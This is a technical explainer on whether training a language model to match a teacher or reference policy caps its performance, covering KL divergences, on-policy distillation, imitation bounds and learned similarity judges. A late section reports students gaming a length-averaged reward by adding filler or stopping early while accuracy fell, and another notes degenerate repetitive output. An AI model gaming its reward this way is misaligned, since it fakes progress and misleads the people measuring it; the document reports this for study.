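# Can distribution-matching rewards push a model beyond its reference policy?

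## What is a distribution-matching reward, and what counts as going beyond the reference policy?

A distribution-matching reward is a training signal that scores a model on how closely its behavior resembles a reference, which can be a larger model, a collection of human-written answers, or one worked answer to the question at hand. Developers use such rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an answer, a procedure assigns that answer a number (the reward), and an update makes highly rewarded answers more probable. Most reinforcement learning instead rewards success at a task. If perfect resemblance already earns the full reward, nothing in the reward would push the model beyond the reference. This is the argument for the cap, the claim that a model trained in this way cannot outperform the policy it imitates. Assessing the claim requires exact definitions of "policy",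 the distance between two policies, and "outperform".

### Policies and scores

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a policy. The situation is the question plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$, written $\pi(y\mid x)$, is the product of its token probabilities.

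Comparing policies also requires a score $r$ for what they do. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, define the performance of a policy as the total score it collects on average. For a model that answers a single question, this expected score is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y).$$

They call the difference $J(\pi_{\text{expert}})-J(\pi)$ the imitation gap. Imitation algorithms try to bring it to zero, and a learner that beats its expert has a negative gap. In their setting, the learner observes the expert's behaviour but not $r$. The score people care about can therefore differ from the reward used in training, and the question is whether training on that reward caps the score at the expert's level.

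For example, suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C. Only A is correct, and it scores 1 while the others score 0. The policy to be imitated gives the answers probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so its expected score is 0.6. The untrained model gives them probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so its expected score is 0.3.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The usual measure of distance between two policies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and its value depends on their order. With $\pi_{\text{target}}$ for the policy to be imitated and $\pi$ for the model in training, the forward KL is

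$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{target}}\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}.$$

It penalises the model for giving little probability to answers that the target often gives. The reverse KL exchanges the two policies:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{target}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)}.$$

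The reverse KL penalises the model for giving probability to answers that the target rarely gives. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) calls the forward KL "zero-avoiding" and the reverse KL "zero-forcing". In the three-answer example, the forward KL is 0.220 and the reverse KL is 0.237, using natural logarithms.

Forward and reverse KL have the same optimum when the model can reproduce the target exactly. The choice between them matters when the model is too small to do that. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) illustrates this with a target with two separate peaks and a student that can form only one. Forward KL spreads the student's probability over both peaks and the empty region between them, whereas reverse KL concentrates it near one peak. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses reverse KL because, under forward KL, a small student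 puts high probability on text that the larger model would almost never produce.

In the experiments in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), forward KL raised the student's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probabilities, while reverse KL lowered it, making the student's output less varied. This held for every teacher, and the choice of divergence had an effect two to three times larger than training on the student's own text. A student that doesn't match its target perfectly therefore misses it in a predictable direction, which depends largely on the divergence.

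### Target and anchor

"Reference policy" has two meanings in this literature, and they lead to opposite expectations about whether a model can go beyond it. It can mean the policy whose behaviour the model is rewarded for reproducing. It can also mean the model's own starting point, as in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), where the model is trained to maximise some other reward but penalised for drifting too far from that starting point.

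A reference policy is a target if the reward measures the model's distance from it, and an anchor if a penalty keeps the model near it while the model is trained on another reward. The claim that a model can't outperform its reference policy is about targets. With an anchor, the model ends up where the other reward and the penalty balance, and it can perform much better there than the anchor does.

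Papers do not always follow this distinction. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025), for instance, uses "target policy" for the model being trained. A model can also have a role other than target or anchor. Song and Zheng point out that the evidence about an answer may come from a model that is neither.

### Three ways to build the reward

The most direct construction is available when the target is a model whose probabilities the developer can read. This is the usual setting of distillation, in which a student model trains on signals from a teacher model. The reward for an answer is the log-ratio

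$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}.$$

Averaged over the student's own answers, this quantity is exactly minus the reverse KL. *MiniPLM* (2024) uses the identity to recast distillation as reward maximisation. On-policy distillation applies it to text that the student itself generates. For a student with adjustable parameters $\theta$ and a collection of questions $\mathcal D$, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, write the objective as

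$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{x\sim \mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

Agarwal and colleagues used forward KL on student-generated text in their basic on-policy loss, and their general method allowed other divergences. Reverse KL has since become the standard choice.

*On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes the procedure. The student generates an answer, and the teacher processes it once to compute the probability it would have given each token. The reward for each token is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, and the student is then trained on these rewards with an ordinary reinforcement-learning update. Each reward is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the negative reverse KL at that position. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language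 Models* (2026), this sampled version is the most common implementation.

Treating each answer in the example as a single action gives these rewards at the start of training:

| Answer | Score | Target | Untrained model | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.69 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.29 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −1.10 |

The reward for an answer changes as the model changes. Answer A earns a positive reward while the model gives it a probability below 0.6 and zero reward at 0.6. Above 0.6 the reward is negative even though A is correct, because the calculation does not take correctness into account.

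An example from Thinking Machines shows the same property at the level of tokens. The answer to the question depended on ice cubes melting in a frying pan, but the student model treated it as pure arithmetic. The reward heavily penalized the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it.

The post also calls reverse KL "unhackable", on the grounds that a low value always corresponds to behaviour that is probable under the teacher. But Gu and colleagues found that their students, especially the small ones, sometimes produced degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, to which the teacher gave high probability. Summing the reward over tokens also favoured very short answers. They countered both problems by mixing the teacher into the sampling and normalising for length. "Unhackable" therefore describes the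 exact optimum better than it describes the training process.

When the target provides examples but no probabilities, a learned discriminator can replace the log-ratio. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) trains a second network to tell the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and rewards the learner when the network cannot. A third construction uses a judge to reward the model's answer for its similarity to a reference answer. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains such a judge on the outputs of many different models. Both constructions estimate the distance to the target, and these estimates can be wrong.

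### Reward maximisation with an anchor

The connection between matching a target and maximising a reward runs through one formula. Suppose a model pursues a reward $r$ while paying a penalty for distance from an anchor:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{anchor}}).$$

The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The optimum has a closed form, which *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* credits to work by Peters and Schaal in 2007 and Go and colleagues in 2023:

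$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Rewriting the objective in terms of $\pi^*$ gives $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the model, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens when the model equals $\pi^*$. Reward maximisation with an anchor is therefore a kind of distribution matching in which the target distribution is not yet available.

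Suppose the anchor in the example is the untrained model and the reward comes from a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an output is correct. The verifier gives a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B and C. With $\beta=0.5$, the formula multiplies the weight of A by $e^2$, about 7.4, and the optimum becomes 0.76 for A, 0.14 for B and 0.10 for C. The expected score is above the 0.6 of the original target because the verifier supplies information that the log-ratio reward lacks, namely which answer is right.

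The formula also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging, as Rafailov and colleagues do, gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given question, so it doesn't affect how the reward ranks those answers. Any two policies that give positive probability to the same answers therefore define a reward for which the first policy would be the ideal result of training with the second as anchor. Rafailov and colleagues used this to train models directly on people's choices between pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. When the first policy is a model after a round of training and the second is the same model before it, the log-ratio is the policy shift, which records what that round changed.

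Yang and colleagues put on-policy distillation into the same form. Adding and subtracting $\log\pi_{\text{anchor}}$ in the distillation objective turns it into

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y\mid x)}\right]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{anchor}}),$$

which is reward maximisation with $\beta=1$. The anchor can be any model, because it cancels. With the untrained model as anchor, the closed form multiplies its probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 by 2, ¾ and ⅓, and returns the target's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The cancellation depends on the equal weighting of reward and penalty; a heavier weight on the reward points past the target, an operation known as extrapolation.

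### Three senses of "beyond"

The most common sense of going beyond a target is a higher average score, $J(\pi)>J(\pi_{\text{target}})$. In the example, any model that gives answer A with probability above 0.6 meets this definition. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports a result of this type. Ye and colleagues used a discriminator to train a 14-billion-parameter student on the answers of GPT-5-Chat, a proprietary teacher that returns only text. On held-out chat prompts, with another model as grader, the student averaged 52.1 and the teacher 51.7. The student had already averaged 50.0 before distillation, so a small gain was enough to pass the teacher, and Ye and colleagues describe the result as comparable performance.

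A stricter sense of going beyond the target is solving problems that it never solves. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. In the example, the target succeeds within five attempts 99% of the time and the untrained model 83% of the time, although their single-attempt scores are 0.6 and 0.3. Raising the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.9 would improve the average by half but add no newly solvable question. Language models give almost every string some tiny probability, so "never" has to mean "not within a stated, large number of attempts". On questions where the target gives the correct answer a probability close to zero, the log-ratio reward discourages learning to solve them, since a student that produces the answer with any regularity receives a very large penalty.

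Whether a model exceeds the best human is judged by a standard outside its training set-up. A student can double its teacher's score and still be far below a competent person, or exactly match a superhuman teacher and surpass every person without going beyond its target. Beating the target and beating the best human are easiest to confuse when the target is human text, because the policy behind a large collection of human answers is a mixture of everyone who contributed, skilled or not. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A model that matched the whole population would assert it about half the time, and a model that never asserted it would beat the target without knowing anything the better-informed half didn't.

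## Why would matching a target policy cap performance at the target's level?

The argument for the cap assumes that a distribution-matching reward is highest only when the model's distribution equals the target's, that training brings the model to that maximum, and that two policies with the same distribution earn the same score. If all three assumptions are true, the trained model scores exactly as well as the target on every measure, and a model that starts out better than its target gets worse. Real training only comes close to the maximum, so the practical question is how far above or below the target a close copy can score.

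### The reward at the target and above it

For the reverse-KL reward, it is a theorem that the maximum lies at the target and nowhere else. Averaged over the model's own answers, the reward satisfies

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\;\le\;\log\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\;\le\;\log 1=0,$$

where the sums run over answers that the model gives with positive probability. The first inequality holds because the logarithm is concave, so an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average. The total reaches zero only when the two policies are equal. Every other policy earns less than a copy does, including policies that answer better.

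In the three-answer example from the previous section, the target gives the correct answer, A, with probability 0.6. The rows below show how matching penalizes a policy that is more accurate than this target. In the rows where A has probability 0.5 or 0.7, B and C share the remaining probability in the target's ratio of three to one.

| Policy | Expected score | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.3 | −0.237 |
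| A with probability 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.020 |
| Exact copy of the target | 0.6 | 0 |
| A with probability 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.022 |
| Always A | 1.0 | −0.511 |

A model that is always right gets a reward of log 0.6, or −0.51. The untrained model gets a higher reward, even though it is right only 30% of the time. Under forward KL, the always-right model does even worse. Its divergence from the target is infinite because it never gives answers B and C, which the target sometimes gives.

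Some methods that learn from examples instead of probabilities have the same resting point. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced one called SPIN. In each round the current model answers the questions in a dataset, and the next version learns to raise the probability of the dataset's answers relative to the current model's. Chen and colleagues prove that the process settles only when the model's distribution equals the dataset's. With the loss function they use, an ideal round produces

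$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda},$$

where a larger $\lambda$ means a smaller step. With $\lambda=2$, the untrained model in the example would raise the probability of A from 0.30 to 0.45, then 0.53, then 0.56, in ever smaller steps toward 0.6.

Chen and colleagues write that a fixed target distribution of human answers "inherently imposes a ceiling" on the model, and they propose changing the target during training to get past it. In their experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2, with gains of 2.7 points in the first round, 1.3 in the second and almost none in the last. This plateau is consistent with a ceiling, but it doesn't by itself show that the target caused it. The target answers also came from OpenAI's models, so any ceiling they imposed was not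 a human one.

### How far a close copy can stray

Suppose the score of every answer lies between 0 and 1. The difference in expected score between the model and the target is

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{target}})=\sum_y\big[\pi(y\mid x)-\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)\big]\,r(x,y).$$

This is largest if the answers that the model gives more often than the target all score 1 and the rest score 0. The difference then equals the total extra probability on those answers, which is the total variation distance (TV) between the two policies:

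$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_{\text{target}})=\tfrac12\sum_y\big|\pi(y\mid x)-\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)\big|.$$

Swapping the scores gives the same number with a minus sign. Pinsker's inequality then connects total variation to the KL divergence, in either order:

$$\big|J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{target}})\big|\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_{\text{target}})\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{target}})}.$$

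A KL divergence of 0.02 therefore allows a gap of up to 0.1 in either direction. A model that close to a target scoring 0.6 can score from about 0.5 to 0.7.

The rows for 0.5 and 0.7 in the table show that a model's score can differ from the target's by nearly as much as the bound allows. Both models have a divergence of about 0.02 from the target, and the worse one gets a slightly higher reward. The reward is almost flat near its maximum, so changing the score by a tenth of a point lowers the reward very little. The bound limits how far the score can be from the target's, but it doesn't determine whether the score is above or below it. The bound gives a strict cap only when the divergence is exactly zero.

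### Long outputs

For long answers, even this limit on the size of the deviation disappears. The KL divergence between two distributions over whole answers is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over text the student writes. This is the chain rule for KL divergence, which *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) uses to define its measure of error. A student that diverges from its teacher by only 0.01 per token therefore accumulates a divergence of 10 over 1,000 tokens. Pinsker's inequality then allows a score gap of 2.24, but scores between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1 anyway. The alternative bound $\sqrt{1-e^{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}}}$, which is tighter for large divergences, still allows a gap of 0.99998. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, the average divergence would have to be no more than 0.00002 per token.

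Two models can differ this much in wording and still be right equally often. KL divergence includes changes in phrasing as well as changes in answers, so a bound based on it has to allow for the worst case, in which the whole difference affects correctness.

Swamy and colleagues obtain more informative bounds by asking for less than equal distributions. In their setting a task lasts $T$ steps, each worth between −1 and 1. A moment is the average of some function of the situation and the action. If the learner matches the expert on the moments of every function in a class, and the unknown score belongs to that class, then the two perform equally well even where their behaviour differs in other ways. When the worst mismatch is $\varepsilon$ per step, the possible gap depends on what the learner matches:

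| What the learner matches | What it needs | Worst-case gap grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step rewards, on its own runs | The environment | $\varepsilon T$ |
| Long-run values, on the expert's recorded runs | Recordings only | $\varepsilon T^2$ |
| Long-run values, on its own runs | The environment and an expert to query | $\varepsilon H T$ |

The quantity $H$ is, roughly, the number of steps the expert needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake.

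Their cliff example explains the square. One wrong action at the first step puts the learner in a state it can never leave, and it loses a point at every later step. Suppose the task has 100 steps and the learner's average error on the expert's recordings is 0.001. If all of that error falls on the first step, the learner goes wrong there 10% of the time and loses about 10 points on average. Matching per-step rewards on the learner's own runs also accounts for the time spent at the bottom of the cliff, which keeps the loss to around 0.1 points. The class of functions contains the negative of each of its members, so the per-step bound also limits how far the learner can exceed the expert.

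On-policy distillation fits the last row, with the teacher as the expert to query. How fast errors accumulate then depends on whether a mistake is recoverable. They add up slowly if the teacher could continue from a faulty line of algebra and still reach the right answer, but can grow with the square of the solution's length if one early slip ruins it.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) bounds the learner's shortfall without any dependence on the number of steps, provided the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. The paper assumes that the total reward for a run is at most $R$. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the shortfall is at most $4R$ times the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole runs. Hellinger distance is another measure that is zero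 only for equal distributions. Ordinary next-step prediction on $n$ demonstrations brings the squared distance below $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ with probability $1-\delta$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. If the expert acts at random, the shortfall shrinks more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner fell no further short of the expert on longer tasks. So a large divergence over a long answer is not inevitable. However, this result assumes that the expert's policy is one the learner can represent.

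### Do students reach the maximum?

That assumption often fails. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) divide a learner's shortfall into three parts. Optimisation error comes from an imperfect search, finite-sample error comes from too few demonstrations, and misspecification error arises when the learner cannot represent the expert's policy. More data and computation reduce the first two but not the third. For instance, a self-driving car that cannot recognise hand gestures cannot copy a human driver who responds to them. In distillation, misspecification usually arises because the student is much smaller than its teacher.

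A student that cannot copy the teacher may also miss the best policy within its reach. Liu and colleagues construct a case with two candidate students, where the bad one often visits a state that the good one would handle poorly but almost never reaches. Common on-policy objectives compare the candidates on runs already collected. When training starts from the bad candidate, those runs often include that state, so the good candidate looks worse and training never switches to it. Giving less weight to text that the candidate being evaluated would rarely produce fixes this.

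*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest case of a student reaching its target's performance and stopping there. The student was Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. The teacher was the same model after training with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, which rewarded it for correct answers. The two shared an architecture, so an exact copy was possible. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, distillation raised the student's average accuracy from 8.7% to 33.4%, the same as the teacher's. On individual sets, the student's final accuracy ranged from 1.6 points below the teacher's to 2.5 points above it. These runs used a version of the log-ratio reward that cuts off extreme values, which made training more stable.

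Wang and colleagues then replaced the teacher with a 4-billion-parameter model trained in the same way, which averaged 54.0%. The student's average rose only one point, to 34.4%, even though the new target was 20 points better, so something other than the target's level was limiting the student.

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) examines such shortfalls by distilling the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into students of 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters, with the clipped log-ratio as the only reward. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. In thinking mode, a model reasons at length before it answers. The last column gives the share of problems that the student solved at least once in 32 or 48 attempts before distillation.

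| Mode | Student | Before | After | Teacher | Before, in many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking | 4B | 0.427 | 0.549 | 0.595 | 0.736 |
| Non-thinking | 1.7B | 0.294 | 0.440 | 0.595 | 0.646 |
| Non-thinking | 0.6B | 0.048 | 0.328 | 0.595 | 0.512 |
| Thinking | 4B | 0.532 | 0.651 | 0.857 | 0.768 |
| Thinking | 1.7B | 0.358 | 0.392 | 0.857 | 0.664 |
| Thinking | 0.6B | 0.238 | 0.294 | 0.857 | 0.591 |

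All the students improved but stayed below the teacher, and the smaller students fell further short. *Solving Without Stopping* also identifies a second ceiling, in the student itself. In all 27 combinations of training route, student size and benchmark, the student's single-attempt accuracy after distillation stayed below the accuracy it had reached with many attempts before distillation. At most an eighth of the gain came from problems the student had never solved.

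The second ceiling is a weaker finding than it may appear, because it compares one attempt with the best of 32 or 48. To exceed this ceiling, a student would have to succeed nearly every time on nearly all the problems it can sometimes solve, or solve many new ones. In a few cases, students did become able to solve more problems. On AIME 2026, a competition for American high-school students, the share of problems that the 4B thinking student could solve at least once rose from 0.40 to 0.70. But Wang and colleagues find a similar pattern with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, where the undistilled model catches up with the distilled ones.

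Training moved students further from their teacher in how often their answers reached the length limit. In thinking mode, the teacher reached it in 4.5% of its answers, while the 0.6B student's rate rose from 39% before distillation to 63% after. *Solving Without Stopping* attributes this to the text on which the reward is computed. Throughout a typical student answer that reached the limit, the teacher's probability of ending the reasoning never exceeded about one in ten million. The teacher stops after a finished derivation, and small students rarely produce one, so the reward didn't encourage them to stop.

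### Skills without facts

A student can fail to match its target even when it has the capacity to do so. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) made teachers by training copies of the student further, so teacher and student always shared an architecture. Some teachers learned new facts, in the form of random tables that map pairs of digits to a digit, which a model can only memorise. Others learned a new skill, which was to combine known facts in a branching calculation, where the student had previously learned only to work along a chain. Tang and Yang then used reverse-KL distillation to train the original student on each teacher.

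Averaged over four models, students of the skilled teachers solved 79.1% of branching calculations with structures they had never seen, compared with 0.7% for students distilled from an unimproved copy of themselves. Students of the teachers that had learned new facts recalled only 13.1% of those facts. For Qwen3-4B, one of the four models, both teachers had reached 100% in their own specialty.

The direction of the divergence accounts for most of the failure. When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, recall rose from 11% to 54% in Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 94% in Gemma-2-2B, another of the models. The two divergences share an optimum but differ in how hard they pull the student toward it. A model computes the probability of each token $k$ from an adjustable number, its logit $z_k$. With $p$ for the student's probabilities and $q$ for the teacher's, the slopes of the two losses are

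$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)}{\partial z_k}=p_k-q_k,\qquad \frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial z_k}=p_k\left(\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\right).$$

The reverse-KL slope contains the factor $p_k$, the probability that the student already gives the token. Suppose the teacher gives the right digit probability 0.99, the student gives it 0.001, and each spreads the rest evenly over the other nine digits. The slope toward the right digit has size 0.99 under forward KL and 0.011 under reverse KL. Reverse KL therefore barely helps a student learn a fact it has never seen.

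The asymmetry also appeared in natural language. A teacher trained on events from 2026 correctly answered 84.6% of questions about them, but its student's accuracy fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. A mathematics teacher with an accuracy of 43.8% raised its student from 17.4% to 23.9%, which closed only about a quarter of the gap between them.

The skill result also suggests that distillation can do more than sharpen what a student could already do. The student could solve almost no branching calculations in a single attempt before it learned to solve most of them. Tang and Yang also cite the Qwen3 technical report, in which on-policy distillation increased the share of mathematics problems solved within 64 attempts, while reinforcement learning from the same starting point did not.

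### When the better teacher is the worse one

A better teacher does not always produce a better student, because students can fall short of their targets. Wang and colleagues found this when they distilled two teachers into Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a version of the student that had only been pretrained. The 1.7B teacher averaged 50.2% on seven benchmarks and its student averaged 28.1%, while the 4B teacher averaged 65.4% and its student 26.7%.

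They explain the reversal by comparing the average log-ratio on the student's correct and incorrect answers. For the 4B teacher, the average was lower on correct answers, so the reward tended to be higher for incorrect ones. A teacher's probabilities reflect its own writing style as well as its judgement of correctness, and on text from a much weaker model, the difference in style can have the larger effect.

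The size of the effect is uncertain. Wang and colleagues describe the 4B teacher's student as stuck near 2% on AIME 2025 throughout training, but they report a final score of 13.5%, against 13.7% for the other student. When the student was the stronger Qwen3-1.7B, the 4B teacher was better by a point on average. The reversal therefore depends more on the distance between teacher and student than on the teacher's strength.

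### What would have to be false

A reward based on the exact divergence peaks only at the target, but training programs often compute something else. Wang and colleagues describe a common version of the reward that averages the log-ratio over the tokens of an answer. A wrong solution of 100 tokens with a total log-ratio of −50 has an average of −0.5. If the student adds 900 tokens of filler that the teacher finds as probable as the student does, the average improves to −0.05. In their runs, the computed reward rose in this way while accuracy fell. Other students stopped after a safe opening sentence, before the steps on which they would have lost reward. Such errors in the reward could produce a model better than the target only if they favoured better answers, either by luck or because the developer had added information about quality.

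Contrary to the premise, training doesn't reach the maximum in most of these experiments, and the student usually ends up below the target. A student can end up above the target only if it copies the target's correct answers more faithfully than its mistakes. The model that gives A with probability 0.7 deviates from the target in this way, and it loses only 0.022 in reward. Students that outperform their teachers, and strong models that outperform the weak models whose labels they were trained on, would have to deviate in the same way.

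Two policies with the same distribution get the same score by definition if they answer the same questions and choose answers from that distribution in the same way. Their scores can differ if the policies match only on the training questions and are scored on others. Their scores can also differ if they choose answers differently. In the example, an exact copy of the target scores 0.6 when it samples from its distribution, as the target does, and 1.0 when it always gives its most probable answer.

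## Does a learned judge of similarity reward answers better than the target's?

The argument that a policy can't surpass its target assumes that the reward is computed from the target's own probabilities. When the target supplies only examples, a second model must learn to judge how closely answers resemble them, and its errors could in principle lead a policy to do better than the examples. In published experiments, policies trained with such judges usually outperform policies trained to copy the same examples directly. None of the experiments below shows a policy clearly beating whoever produced the examples, though several do not make that comparison.

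### Adversarial imitation step by step

Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) alternates between two steps. It first trains a discriminator on the demonstrations and the current policy's behaviour to estimate $D(y)$, the probability that $y$ came from the demonstrator. It then uses reinforcement learning to make behaviour with a high $D(y)$ more probable. The next round retrains the discriminator on the new policy's behaviour.

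For single answers, the discriminator maximises

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{target}}}[\log D(y)]+\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[\log(1-D(y))].$$

The best possible discriminator is $D^*(y)=\pi_{\text{target}}(y)/(\pi_{\text{target}}(y)+\pi(y))$. GAIL's reward is $-\log(1-D(y))$, which for this discriminator equals $\log(1+\pi_{\text{target}}(y)/\pi(y))$. In the running example, the target gives answers A, B and C probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward for each answer depends on the policy against which the discriminator was last trained:

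| Answer | Untrained model | Exact copy of the target | A with probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Once the policy equals the target, $D^*$ is one half for every answer, so every answer gets a reward of log 2, or 0.69. This reward no longer distinguishes one policy from another, and a model that always answered A would get the same 0.69 as one that always answered C. If the policy drifts to a probability of 0.7 for A, the next discriminator rewards the wrong answers more, which pushes the policy back toward the target.

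This correction depends on retraining. Suppose the developer trains the discriminator once, against the untrained model, and then freezes it. The best policy under the rewards in the first column always answers A and scores 1.0, above the target's 0.6. But A gets the highest reward only because the target raises A's probability most relative to the untrained model. If that model had started with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, B would get the highest reward, and a policy that maximised reward without a penalty for drifting would always be wrong. A frozen discriminator can therefore reward other behaviour more than the target's, even when that behaviour is no better.

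### Properties that the judge does not measure

A discriminator may also receive only a summary of each answer. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes each answer by eight numbers: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, the shares of five topics, and length. Its method, PARED, trains a simple classifier on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. The classifier does no better than chance exactly when the averages of all these quantities are the same for the demonstrations and the policy's answers. A factual error that leaves the eight numbers unchanged does not change the reward.

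In the respects that the judge does not measure, the policy's behaviour depends on where it started. PARED penalises distance from an anchor policy, so the closed-form optimum given earlier for reward maximisation with an anchor applies. Two answers $y$ and $y'$ with the same features earn the same reward, which leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y'\mid x)}.$$

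Suppose a discriminator in the running example can tell C from the other answers but cannot tell A from B. A policy that matches the target as far as this discriminator can tell gives A and B a total probability of 0.9, split in the anchor's ratio. If the anchor is the untrained model, whose ratio of A to B is three to four, A gets a probability of 0.39, below the target's 0.6. If the anchor favours A by nine to one, A gets 0.81. The second policy outperforms its target, but the information that A is better than B came from the anchor, not the reward.

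### POLAR's training and its reference answers

A GAIL discriminator has to be trained from scratch for each demonstrator. Dou and colleagues built a judge, POLAR, that instead takes the target's behaviour as an input. Given a question $x$, a reference answer from the target and a candidate answer, it returns a score $r(x,\text{reference},\text{candidate})$.

Its pre-training data came from 184 language models and model checkpoints and ran to 3.6 trillion tokens. For each opening passage of text, one randomly chosen model wrote two continuations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and a different model wrote one, $b$. The judge learns to give the pair from the same model the higher score, by minimising

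$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,a_1,a_2)-r(x,a_1,b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Quality plays no part in this loss. If a weak model wrote the reference, the loss favours another weak continuation over a strong model's.

Fine-tuning adds information about quality. Annotators ranked three answers to each of 150,000 questions, and the judge then learned from the ranking $y_1\succ y_2\succ y_3$ by minimising

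$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_1,y_2)-r(x,y_1,y_3)\big).$$

The reference in this loss is always the top-ranked answer, so the judge learns which of two worse answers is closer to the best one. The loss never includes a candidate that people preferred to the reference, so it doesn't train the judge to score such a candidate above a copy of the reference. The judge might still do so by generalising from the rankings, but the main accuracy test would not reveal this, because it also uses the top-ranked answer as the reference and has the judge choose between the second and the third. An appendix describes the training pairs differently, with the first and second answers as the positive pair and the second and third as the negative one. If the reference comes first in each pair, the candidate is still always the worse answer.

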